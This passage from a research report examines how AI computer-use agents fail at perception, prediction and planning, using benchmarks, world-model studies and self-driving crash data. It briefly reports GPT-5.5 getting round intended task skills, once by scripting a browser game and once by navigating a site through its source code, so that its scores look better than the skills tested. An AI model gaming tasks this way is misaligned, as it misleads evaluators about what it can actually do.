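| Yuan and colleagues | Four models on OSWorld 2.0 | Runs with notable trouble using what is visible on the screen | 20% to 61% |

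The success rates are more informative because they limit how many tasks grounding errors could have spoiled. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 16.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, so grounding errors spoiled at most about one task in six. Xie and colleagues' GPT-4V agents failed around nine tasks in ten and misclicked in three quarters of those failures, or roughly two thirds of all runs. Not all of those misclicks decided the outcome, but an agent that misclicked that often could hardly complete 83.5% of the tasks.

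Two features of the benchmark weaken this inference. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, an assessment of what the benchmark measures, notes that many of the tasks don't require a graphical interface. An agent that types commands into a terminal needs no grounding, so part of the rise may come from better coding. The benchmark also changed in July 2025, when XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains it, released OSWorld-Verified after working through more than 300 reports of problems. Some of the tasks that agents failed in 2024 may therefore have been faulty. The revision also means that 83.5% and the students' 72.36% come from different versions of the test.

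### Longer work: OSWorld 2.0

According to Epoch AI, most OSWorld tasks are simple and take people a few minutes and fewer than ten actions. In June 2026 Yuan and colleagues released OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task the agent has to claim expenses for a conference trip, and in another it has to rebuild a machine part from an engineering drawing. The benchmark has copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Messages can arrive while the agent works, and in some tasks it can put questions to a simulated user. A scoring program checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets all of them, but a partial score gives credit for the checkpoints it meets.

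All the models worked from screenshots, with a limit of 500 steps. The table gives each model's best setting.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

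These scores are from June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The two columns show that the best agents did about half of what the tasks required but seldom finished them. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

#### Facts that are hidden, numerous, contradictory or changing

Yuan and colleagues trace many of the failures to information that an agent has to recover and keep current. They distinguish four such demands.

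Some facts the agent needs are not in the instruction or anywhere obvious. In the expense task, the form requires an employee number and a cost centre, which the agent can find only by opening a report the user submitted earlier. Other tasks involve many similar items, such as rows in an order form or events in a calendar, and an agent may apply a rule to some and forget it for the rest. Sources can also contradict each other, so the agent has to work out which message supersedes which. Some facts change while the agent is working.

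One task combines several of these demands. The agent has to fill in a purchase order according to rules a manager posted in the team chat. While the agent reads the requests, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. An agent that read the chat only once would get the form wrong, even if it understood the rules perfectly. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a late approval for one of the purchases. MiniMax M3 picked up most of the early rules and some of the corrections but missed the same approval.

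Long runs also give an agent time to lose what it has already read. In the expense task, one run lasted 493 steps across five applications. The agent found the policy, the receipts, the bank charges and the employee number, and it submitted the claim. It still scored only 0.76, because it had entered a wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Yuan and colleagues attribute such losses to the way agents store facts, often only in a compressed version of their own reasoning. An exact figure can drop out of the summary long before the agent needs it. (Agents also dropped requirements from their plans and skipped final checks, which are planning and checking failures.)

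Yuan and colleagues conclude that all current agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state. To reach this conclusion, they labelled runs by three models according to whether the agent had met a given difficulty and failed because of it. The plain scores don't show the same pattern:

| Demand | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, partial score | GPT-5.5, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring hidden facts | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
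| Tracking many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Resolving conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Responding to mid-task changes | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Exact positions and shapes | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Acting on a moving screen | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |

On the four demands that concern hidden or changing facts, both models averaged about 49%, very close to their score on the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on tasks that needed exact positions. Yuan and colleagues warn that these scores can mislead, because a run may fail for a reason unrelated to the demand, or succeed through a shortcut. Most tasks also involve several demands. The labels are better for finding causes, but they depend on judgement. Hidden and changing facts clearly stop many runs, but these results don't establish that they are harder for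 agents than precise visual work.

State tracking improves with capability. Qwen 3.7-Plus scored between 16% and 29% on the same four demands, and the stronger models scored roughly twice as high or more. But even the best agents remain far from reliable on tasks of this length.

#### Exact positions and shapes

To press a button, an agent only has to recognise a familiar object and click anywhere inside it. Other tasks leave much less room for error. In the engineering task, an agent read the dimensions on the drawing and wrote a program that built a recognisable bracket. The holes and overall size were mostly right, but the diameter of the main cylinder and the shape of a slot were wrong, and the run scored 0.35.

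Another task asks the agent to black out every spider in a 19-second clip from a video game. The agent used the right video tool and kept the length and frame rate correct. To find the spiders, it looked at sampled still frames and estimated a rectangle for each stretch of the clip. About 8.5 seconds in, the black rectangle was on the right while the spider was on the left. Elsewhere, the rectangle covered about 30% of the picture, hiding much of the scenery as well as the spiders. This run scored 0.69.

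The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent's perception. Yuan and colleagues counted a task as easy for agents if their average partial score was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. The hard ones clustered among tasks that need quick reactions to a moving screen or a visual check of the result.

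### When the screenshot is out of date

An agent can read a screenshot correctly and still be wrong about what is on the screen when it acts. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to choose a hotel room on a booking site, but a promotional pop-up drifts across the page and gets in the way. The agent takes a screenshot and correctly locates the pop-up's close button, but the pop-up moves before the agent clicks. The click lands where the button used to be, and the same thing happens after the next screenshot.

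The click succeeds only if the button moves less than about half its width between the screenshot and the click. If the button is 20 pixels wide and the agent takes five seconds, the pop-up must move slower than two pixels per second. Longer reasoning makes a miss more likely because it gives the pop-up more time to move. A miss here is a state-tracking error, because the agent treated an old observation as the present state. Grounding worked, since the agent located the button correctly, and so did execution, since the mouse went where the agent sent it. If the agent had noticed the movement but misjudged where the button would be, the miss would have been a prediction error.

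Yuan and colleagues call this a structural limitation that no amount of reasoning can overcome in agents that work from separate screenshots, but their own records show two models completing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 met the moving pop-up and still reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 worked around the pop-up after several failed attempts. It read the website's source code, found internal commands that opened the hotel page, and finally typed the checkout page's address.

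In another task, GPT-5.5 had to play a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. It added a script to the page to read the pixels and press the keys. Yuan and colleagues labelled this success as not testing the intended skill. Such workarounds help explain why GPT-5.5 has the highest score on moving screens in the table above, though that score is based on only six tasks.

Fixing stale observations may therefore depend as much on the harness as on the model. If an agent can name the close button and let the harness look up its position when it clicks, the delay no longer matters. A script that reacts on the agent's behalf, like the one in the dinosaur game, works for the same reason. An agent that can only look at a screen and move a mouse can't use either method.

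### When two models read the same picture differently

Benchmarks such as OSWorld reveal misreadings only indirectly, through failed tasks. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured them directly in agents that pair a planner model, which sets the next sub-goal, with an actor model, which chooses the individual moves.

The researchers used 200 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and 150 levels of MiniGrid, in which an agent moves through small rooms with keys and doors. Whenever the planner passed a sub-goal to the actor, both models filled in the same short form about the current picture. In Sokoban, they entered the numbers of boxes, targets, and boxes already on a target, along with the contents of the four squares around the player. Neither model saw the other's answers, and the researchers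 recorded a mismatch if any answer differed.

A mismatch between what the planner and the actor perceive can ruin a game even when both models reason well. In one example, the planner correctly determined that the player should push a box right and then up. The actor misread the box as one column further right than it was, pushed it right twice, and got it permanently stuck.

The researchers then replaced the images with a text version of the same board. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the image result first and the text result second.

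| Planner and actor | Handoffs with a mismatch | Planner's form entirely correct | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in both roles | 26.5% / 9.6% | 88.2% / 98.4% | 86.3% / 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles | 41.6% / 2.5% | 53.7% / 98.7% | 71.8% / 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.9% / 9.4% | 52.0% / 98.9% | 47.2% / 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 in both roles | 44.0% / 41.2% | 67.8% / 69.4% | 23.4% / 42.1% |
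| Qwen3-VL-8B in both roles | 83.6% / 92.2% | 2.6% / 0.8% | 2.2% / 2.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol filled in a form describing a small, simple board without error only about half the time when it saw the board as a picture, but nearly always when it read it as text. Most of its mistakes must therefore have come from misreading the image. Kimi K3 did hardly any better with text, so vision can't explain most of its errors. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, failed in both formats. Filling in the form also takes counting and an understanding of the categories, so a wrong answer isn't always a visual error. The researchers had also switched off extended reasoning, and the models might have read the boards better with it.

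Some mismatches come from chance. The researchers showed models the same 300 observations eight times each, in both roles. When shown a picture, Claude Opus 5 contradicted its own earlier answers in 26% of comparisons as the planner and 29% as the actor. Its planner and actor answers conflicted with each other in 50% of comparisons, so the role, with its different instructions and history, changed what the model reported. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 35%, 42% and 46%, so most of its disagreement was ordinary inconsistency that would also affect an agent with only one model.

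#### Whether the mismatches cause the failures

A mismatch occurred in 85% of the failed runs that Li, Zhang and colleagues analysed. Successful runs contain mismatches too, so they may not have caused all of those failures. With Claude Opus 5 in both roles, 26.5% of handoffs had a mismatch. If mismatches were independent, about 79% of runs with five handoffs would contain at least one, yet this pair solved 86.3% of its levels. Many mismatches must have been harmless, such as a miscount of boxes that didn't affect the next move.

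A controlled test provides better evidence of cause. The researchers kept the picture, the sub-goal and the actor the same and changed only the extra information given to the actor. When the sub-goal was impossible, the right response was to hand control back to the planner. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 0.4% of the time without help and 94.5% of the time with relevant facts about the board from Claude Opus 5. A form filled in with random values and a passage of irrelevant text had no such effect. When the sub-goal was possible, the relevant facts raised the share of useful first moves from 69.9% to 94.5%. Because these facts were chosen for their relevance, they may have directed the actor's attention as well as informed it about the board.

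The researchers also used oracle substitution in whole games, giving the models the true answers to the form. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, mismatches fell from 61.9% to 7.3% of handoffs and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. With answers from Claude Opus 5 instead, success rose almost as much, to 80.1%.

The size of that gain is uncertain. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the oracle runs as Sokoban only, but the starting figure of 47.2% is identical to the pair's result on Sokoban and MiniGrid combined. In another of their experiments, the pair solved only 38.6% of the MiniGrid tasks, so its starting rate on Sokoban alone was probably higher than 47.2% and the real gain smaller than 37 points. The comparison between images and text avoids this problem because the levels were the same in both conditions. The pair's success rose from 47.2% with images to 78.8% with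 text, so misreading the picture was clearly a major cause of its failures.

For other pairs, it mattered much less. When GPT-5.5 replaced Terra as the actor, the oracle made more than 90% of both models' forms correct, but success rose only from 67.8% to 72.2%. Those two models must have failed mostly for other reasons, or misread things that made little difference.

Li, Zhang and colleagues built a harness that pauses the game when the two models' forms differ, shows both models the disputed answers and lets them discuss for up to three rounds. It raised success on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4% for Sol and Terra. On OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, it added at most one percentage point to the stronger of two ordinary designs. The desktop form asked only general questions, such as which program was active and whether a dialog box was open, so it may have missed the disagreements that mattered.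 It is also possible that modern agents seldom misread an ordinary desktop badly enough for discussion to help.

### Is perception nearly solved?

The claim is close to true for ordinary interface elements on a still screen, but false for exact geometry, screens that move, and facts that are hidden or change during the work. Yuan and colleagues write that agents on OSWorld 2.0 no longer struggle with basic control of the interface. Yet when they labelled the behaviour in each run, they recorded trouble with the visible screen in 46% of runs by Claude Opus 4.7, 53% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% by MiniMax M3. The label covers misread layouts and selections as well as wrong coordinates.

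Both findings can be right because the runs are so long. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task when performing one action at a time. An agent that misread only one screen in 500 would still misread at least one in 47% of runs that long. The annotators were told to ignore isolated slips, so the true rate is probably higher than one in 500, but it could still be low enough for an agent to do well on short tasks. Many of the misreadings also did no lasting damage; the label records only that the trouble occurred, not whether it decided the outcome.

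GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of trouble, 20%, but it also used the screen least. It relied on visible clicking to a meaningful extent in only 29 of the 108 tasks, compared with 87 for Claude Opus 4.7, and otherwise worked mostly through code and files. If all the recorded trouble arose in tasks with visible clicking, GPT-5.5 had trouble in 22 of 29 such tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 50 of 87, which would make GPT-5.5 the worse of the two at using a screen. An agent can reduce its perception errors by using the screen less, and this benefits the user wherever a program can be operated another way. It also carries risks. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row that it should have left alone.

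Training can reduce misreadings. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters on examples in which the planner and actor described the board consistently and corrected their disagreements. On Sokoban, the share of entirely correct forms was 36.5 to 48 percentage points higher than for models trained on similar data without these selected and corrected examples. However, they trained a separate copy of the model for each game, so the result doesn't show that learning to read one kind of picture helps a model read another.

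## Prediction: foreseeing what other actors and one's own actions will do

Prediction means estimating the next state from the present state and a possible action. A driver about to pull out of a side street has to estimate where the car and an approaching van will be in three seconds. The car's movement depends on the driver's own action, but the van's driver is another actor, who may or may not react to the car. Automated cars depend heavily on forecasts of other road users. An agent working alone on a computer mostly has to foresee the effects of its own clicks and commands.

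Researchers call a model that makes such estimates a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including web pages, phones and tool calls. It defines a text world model as a generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's current action. That observation may not reveal the whole next state. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that a tool call can change things the agent can't see directly, such as database records. The agent may then discover a wrong prediction only many steps later, or never.

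### Prediction errors that look like planning errors

In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car that had approached slowly from the side. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), the robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep moving forward, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass, and the robotaxi braked too late.

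A robotaxi steered towards a car that was giving way. The company's report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025), gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph. Someone who saw only the movements would probably blame planning, but the same manoeuvre could have been sensible if the car had kept moving. The confidence of the prediction matters as well as the direction of the error, because the same planner might have braked earlier if the forecast had left a substantial chance that the car would stop.

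Published error counts include similar cases. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tested 18 language models on planning for simulated household agents. The models often left out a necessary step, such as opening a closed box before fetching an object from it. The paper counts this as a "missing step", a type of planning error, but traces many such errors to overlooked preconditions, the conditions that must hold for an action to work. A model that overlooks a precondition wrongly predicts that the action will succeed.

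*Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes loops as a common planning failure, in which an agent keeps choosing actions that return the screen to its current state. It reports that previewing the outcomes of actions reduces these loops. If a better forecast is enough to end a loop, the loop was at least partly caused by poor prediction.

### Crashes by human drivers

The largest collections of errors sorted by stage come from human driving. NHTSA investigated a sample of 5,470 US crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned each a critical reason, roughly the last failure in the chain of events. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) attributes about 41% of the crashes with a driver-related critical reason to recognition errors, 33% to decision errors and 11% to performance errors, with margins of error of two to four percentage points. There is no separate category for prediction,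 so a driver who sees an oncoming car but misjudges its speed fits most naturally under decision errors.

In 2020 Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey. They asked which ones would remain if automated vehicles perceived better than people but made the same decisions about risk. As IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains, they used five categories:

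- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or noticing a hazard too late
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap, a speed or another road user's intentions
- planning and deciding, such as driving too fast or following too closely
- execution and performance, such as a badly controlled evasive manoeuvre
- incapacitation, such as drunkenness or falling asleep.

Errors of perception alone accounted for 23% of crashes, and incapacitation for another 10%. The researchers assumed that automated vehicles would prevent these crashes, about a third of the total, and that the rest might still happen. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40% of all crashes.

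Critics objected to the estimate as either too low or too high. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, rejected the assumption that automation helps only with perception and incapacitation (Awesome Capital, *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of U.S. crashes*, 2020). Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, thought that even a third was too optimistic (Transport Topics, *Study: Autonomous Vehicles Won't Make Roads Completely Safe*).

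The consortium's objection is strong for speeding, because developers can program a car to obey the limit. It is weaker for prediction, because a car can't use traffic rules to determine whether the driver at the next junction is about to pull out. The estimate may also be too low because it doesn't count a crash as preventable by better perception if the driver both noticed a hazard late and drove too fast, though noticing it earlier might have been enough to prevent the crash. It could instead be too high, because it assumes perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. According to CarSifu's *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows*, Cicchino said the study aimed to show what would happen if developers did not deal with the other errors. The study is therefore a conditional estimate about human errors, and it doesn't measure which errors automated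 vehicles make.

### Crashes and recalls of automated vehicles

In March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, its software first struggled to identify the pedestrian, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the vehicle, and finally failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre. A study that allowed only one cause per crash would leave out two of these errors.

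Zoox's later recalls also have causes at different stages. An NHTSA report describes a test vehicle that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle then hit the vehicle from behind. eWeek's *Amazon's Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* covers a recall over unsafe lane crossings, and a 2026 NHTSA notice concerns heavy smoke.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Likely stage |
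|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 258 | Unexpected hard braking | Unclear |
| May 2025 | 270 | Wrong forecast of a slowly approaching car | Prediction |
| December 2025 | 332 | 62 unsafe lane crossings between August and December | Planning |
| 2026 | 105 | Possible failure to detect heavy smoke | Perception |

The cause of the hard braking is unclear because the software may have misjudged the cyclist's position, expected the cyclist to swerve, or reacted too strongly to a correct forecast. The lane crossings look like planning errors because Zoox said they were common among human drivers but fell short of its own safety standards.

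These recalls show that automated vehicles still made prediction errors in 2025, but they can't show a trend. A recall describes a fault that a company found and reported, not how often the fault occurred per mile. A software update can also correct a specific fault without improving the car's predictions in general.

### How forecasts of road users improve with scale

Engineers can measure forecasting on its own by comparing predicted movements with what road users then did. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports on 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, trained on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of history covering the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users. It then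 forecast the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. Other software had already turned the sensor data into this description, so the models did no perception.

The models work much like language models, with small movements in place of words. At each moment, a model assigns a probability to every movement that a road user might make next. Its loss, the measure of error in training, is low if it gave high probabilities to the movements that really happened. For the best combination of model size and data at each computing budget, the loss fitted this formula:

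L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is the computation used in training, b is a negative number and L∞ is the floor of the loss. Every tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, so with ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

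Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor comes mainly from limited data, overlapping training examples and the simplified description of the scene, all of which developers could improve. The floor may also reflect real uncertainty, which a larger model can't remove. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may not have decided whether to cross.

#### Whether better forecasts meant better driving

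A model can match recorded driving well and still drive badly, because recorded road users never react to its choices. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore tested driving in closed-loop simulation, where each action affects what happens next. They briefly retrained each model to plan only for the Waymo car along a given route, then ran 30-second scenarios with recorded and simulated traffic. Ten times per second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the software chose one for the car to follow that was close to the others, with a preference for progress.

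A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or progressed much more or much less than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation rose, much as the loss did. Earlier studies had often found that forecasting recorded driving well did not lead to good closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that those studies compared models with different designs, whereas their own models differed mainly in scale.

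The result is good evidence that this kind of training improves driving, but it doesn't isolate prediction. The networks had learned to forecast both the Waymo car's movements and everyone else's, so the larger ones may also have become better at planning. Fewer failures don't necessarily mean fewer collisions, because the measure includes driving too cautiously or too assertively. The budgets span little more than two orders of magnitude, which Baniodeh and colleagues consider too narrow to establish a power law for driving failures.

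### When an error changes the decision

A more accurate picture or forecast improves driving only if it leads to a different action. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) illustrates this for perception with a car two metres wide in the middle of a road six metres wide. A traffic cone stands between two and three metres to one side of the centre line, well clear of the car's path. The perception system wrongly places it within one metre of the centre line, on the same side. The penalty is 10 points for hitting the cone, 5 for braking hard, and zero for driving past.

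With the correct position, the car would drive on and lose no points. The wrong position makes it seem that driving on would lose 10 points, so the car brakes unnecessarily and loses 5. If the system had instead placed the cone to the other side, the error would be five metres rather than two, but the car would still drive past without losing points.

The direction of an error matters too. If the cone were in the car's path but the system placed it two metres to the side, the car would drive into it and lose 10 points instead of 5. Li and Yang therefore split each perception error into a part that affects the comparison between actions and a part that doesn't. In their example, only a third of the squared error affects the choice between driving on and braking. Under the same formula, that fraction is zero for the five-metre error.

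A forecasting error likewise matters only if it changes what the agent does. If a car is going to give way to a cyclist anyway, slightly misjudging the cyclist's speed does no harm. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), predicted outcomes changed a language-model agent's intended action in 1,614 of 17,867 steps (9%) of simulated household tasks. In the other 91%, even a perfect forecast could have helped only if it had led the agent to choose a different action.

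### Agents with access to a simulator

If poor forecasts are what holds agents back, perfect ones should help a great deal. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Before acting, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment. The agents played two grid games, navigated through rooms, and manipulated objects with a robot arm.

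When agents could choose whether to use a simulator, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of runs, and its average success rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all runs, and its average success fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average results were worse on every task than without a simulator. Agents often got stuck in loops or kept planning without making progress.

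Part of this decline may come from the set-up. In the published procedure, a simulated action counts toward the run's step limit just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates every move gets half as many real moves. GPT-5 still did better with the simulator in both grid games, rising from 77% to 89% in one and from 6% to 14% in the other.

#### True screenshots of the future

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran a similar test on 360 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified. At each step, a model proposed three actions and then, acting as a judge, chose one. In some runs the judge also saw what each action would lead to over the next one to three steps, either as a text prediction or as real screenshots. They obtained the screenshots by saving the state of the virtual computer, carrying out the action and restoring the state.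 They also gave some agents a tutorial for the task. The table shows success with Qwen3-VL-32B and a limit of 50 steps.

| What the judge saw of the future | No tutorial | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Text predictions | 47.0% to 49.4% | 51.5% to 54.0% |
| Real screenshots | 46.8% to 50.6% | 57.5% to 58.0% |

A tutorial alone raised success by ten percentage points. Real screenshots of the next two steps added about three points without a tutorial, but less than one point with one. Knowing the effects of actions may still be important, because a tutorial supplies some of the same knowledge as a forecast by explaining what buttons and menus do. It also suggests which actions to consider.

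Nguyen and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to look for the causes of 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real screenshots. The most common cause was misjudging whether the task was complete, which often led the agent to stop too early. The second most common was failing to recognise which action would make progress. These agents had correct forecasts of the next few steps but used them badly. However, all three models tested came from the Qwen family, and none had been trained to judge future screens.

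#### The decision value of a forecast

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, propose a measure called decision value, which is how much better an evaluator chooses between actions when it receives predictions than an evaluator with the same training that receives none. They trained such pairs of evaluators on recorded phone tasks and scored each evaluator by the probability that it rates an action that matches the recording above one that doesn't. Predicted next screens changed this score by less than 0.001. The evaluator trained without predictions already scored 0.17 to 0.18 higher than the original agent's own confidence.

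These predictions came from an imperfect model and covered only one step, so better or longer forecasts might still help. The result also helps explain the gains reported in other studies. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) and *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) both found that agents succeeded more often with methods that learn or simulate the effects of actions. But adding a forecaster often gives an agent a new way to compare actions too, and if the new agent is compared only with the original, the forecast gets credit for both changes.

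*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) largely isolates the effect of forecasting by keeping the agent, the method of proposing actions and the method of choosing between them the same. It changed only the forecaster, which received an estimate of facts that the screen doesn't show. Success rose by 2.0 points with GPT-5.4 and 2.6 points with Qwen3-VL-8B. Better forecasts can therefore help, though the gains here were small.

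Imagining the future may also help an agent by reminding it of facts it already has. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes much of the benefit to this effect and recommends comparing forecasts with placebo notes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that warnings about predicted consequences had inconsistent effects on safety, and that unreliable predictions could not fully explain the inconsistency.

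### Direct tests of predicting an action's effects

Simulator experiments measure how much a forecast helps an agent, but not how well the agent can forecast unaided. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested unaided forecasting in their transition-modelling task, where a language model had to write down the preconditions and effects of household actions. One score measured how well these matched definitions written by experts, and another measured how often a planning program could find a plan using the model's definitions. They used two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and the VirtualHome result comes first in each pair of numbers below.

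| Model | Match with experts' definitions | Plans found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.9% / 35.0% | 28.7% / 29.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.4% / 55.1% | 12.2% / 78.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.3% / 51.6% | 30.4% / 64.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.8% / 63.4% | 61.8% / 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.1% / 45.8% | 91.9% / 39.0% |
| o1-preview | 48.0% / 69.5% | 72.4% / 89.0% |

In the Llama and Claude 3 families, the larger model matched the experts better on both simulators. The number of plans found is a less reliable guide. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest number on VirtualHome despite matching the experts poorly. If a model leaves out the requirement to hold a toothbrush before brushing teeth, a plan is easier to find, but it would fail when the agent tried to carry it out.

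Text games provide another direct test, because the game program computes the exact state after every action. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) found GPT-4 unreliable at predicting that state. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that, on the same data, all its models did much better when the action changed nothing. A model can get those cases right by copying the current state, so a high average score can hide poor predictions for the actions that matter most, those that change the state. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* describes the same weakness in models that draw the next screen, which sometimes reproduce the current screen when much of it should have changed.

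Some effects of an agent's own actions have hardly been tested. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases in which merely reading something removes an option the agent needs later, and it reports no known earlier benchmark for this.

There is much less direct evidence about prediction than about the other stages, partly because the common labelling schemes have no category for it. The best evidence that prediction errors shrink with capability comes from road-user forecasting, over a limited range of model sizes. The household action scores above show the same tendency, but they come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

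As with grounding errors, success rates limit how often prediction errors can cause computer-use agents to fail. On OSWorld-Verified, that is at most about one task in six. On OSWorld 2.0, even the best agent failed about four tasks in five, so the limit is too loose to be informative.

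## Planning: understanding the goal and choosing the steps

An agent can read the screen correctly and know what every action would do, yet still choose the wrong steps because it is pursuing the wrong goal or has a bad plan for reaching the right one. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether language models can plan. Recent results have largely settled that they can for puzzles with fully stated rules, but agents still leave out parts of ordinary tasks.

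### Five kinds of planning error

An agent can misunderstand the goal. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which robots carry balls between rooms. In one case both balls were already in the right room, so there was nothing to do, but o1-preview mistook the other room for the goal and planned to move the balls there.

A plan can omit a requirement. In a task from *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, a user wanted a library catalogue to match imported authors to existing records by their external identifiers, add any new identifiers to the record, and report an error if identifiers conflicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash planned the matching in detail but left out the other two requirements.

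An agent can put steps in the wrong order. In a bartending puzzle that Wang, Li and colleagues used, a robot needs a free hand to fill a glass. GPT-4's plan had the robot fill a glass while both hands were full, instead of putting something down first.

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose a poor strategy. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a role-playing game in which an agent makes equipment to fight monsters. The agent may make a sword perfectly and then lose because the monster resists that kind of damage.

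Finally, an agent can fail to revise a plan. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had one agent design a program and another write it. They believe the second agent, which also had the original requirements, tended to follow the design even where the design was flawed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the designer cut the share of requirements met from 53.5% to 32.8%.

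An agent that overlooks a requirement stated in the task has made a planning error, because the requirement is part of the goal, whereas missing a rule on a page it visits is a perception error.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can neither produce reliable plans nor check them without outside help. Their argument has five steps:

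1. Planning takes two abilities. A planner must know which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. It must also assemble actions into a sequence in which no step blocks or undoes another.
2. Language models have much of the knowledge, because people have written so much about how to do things. But assembling a sequence takes reasoning, and a model spends the same time on each token (a word or piece of a word) however hard the question is. A system like that can't be working the answer out.
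3. A model must therefore be retrieving plans that resemble those in its training data. If so, renaming the actions and objects should ruin its performance, although the logic of the problem stays the same. In tests, it did.
4. Models can't check plans either, so they can't repair them by criticising their own work. GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed its own solutions to a puzzle about colouring a network, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and went on to replace them with wrong ones.
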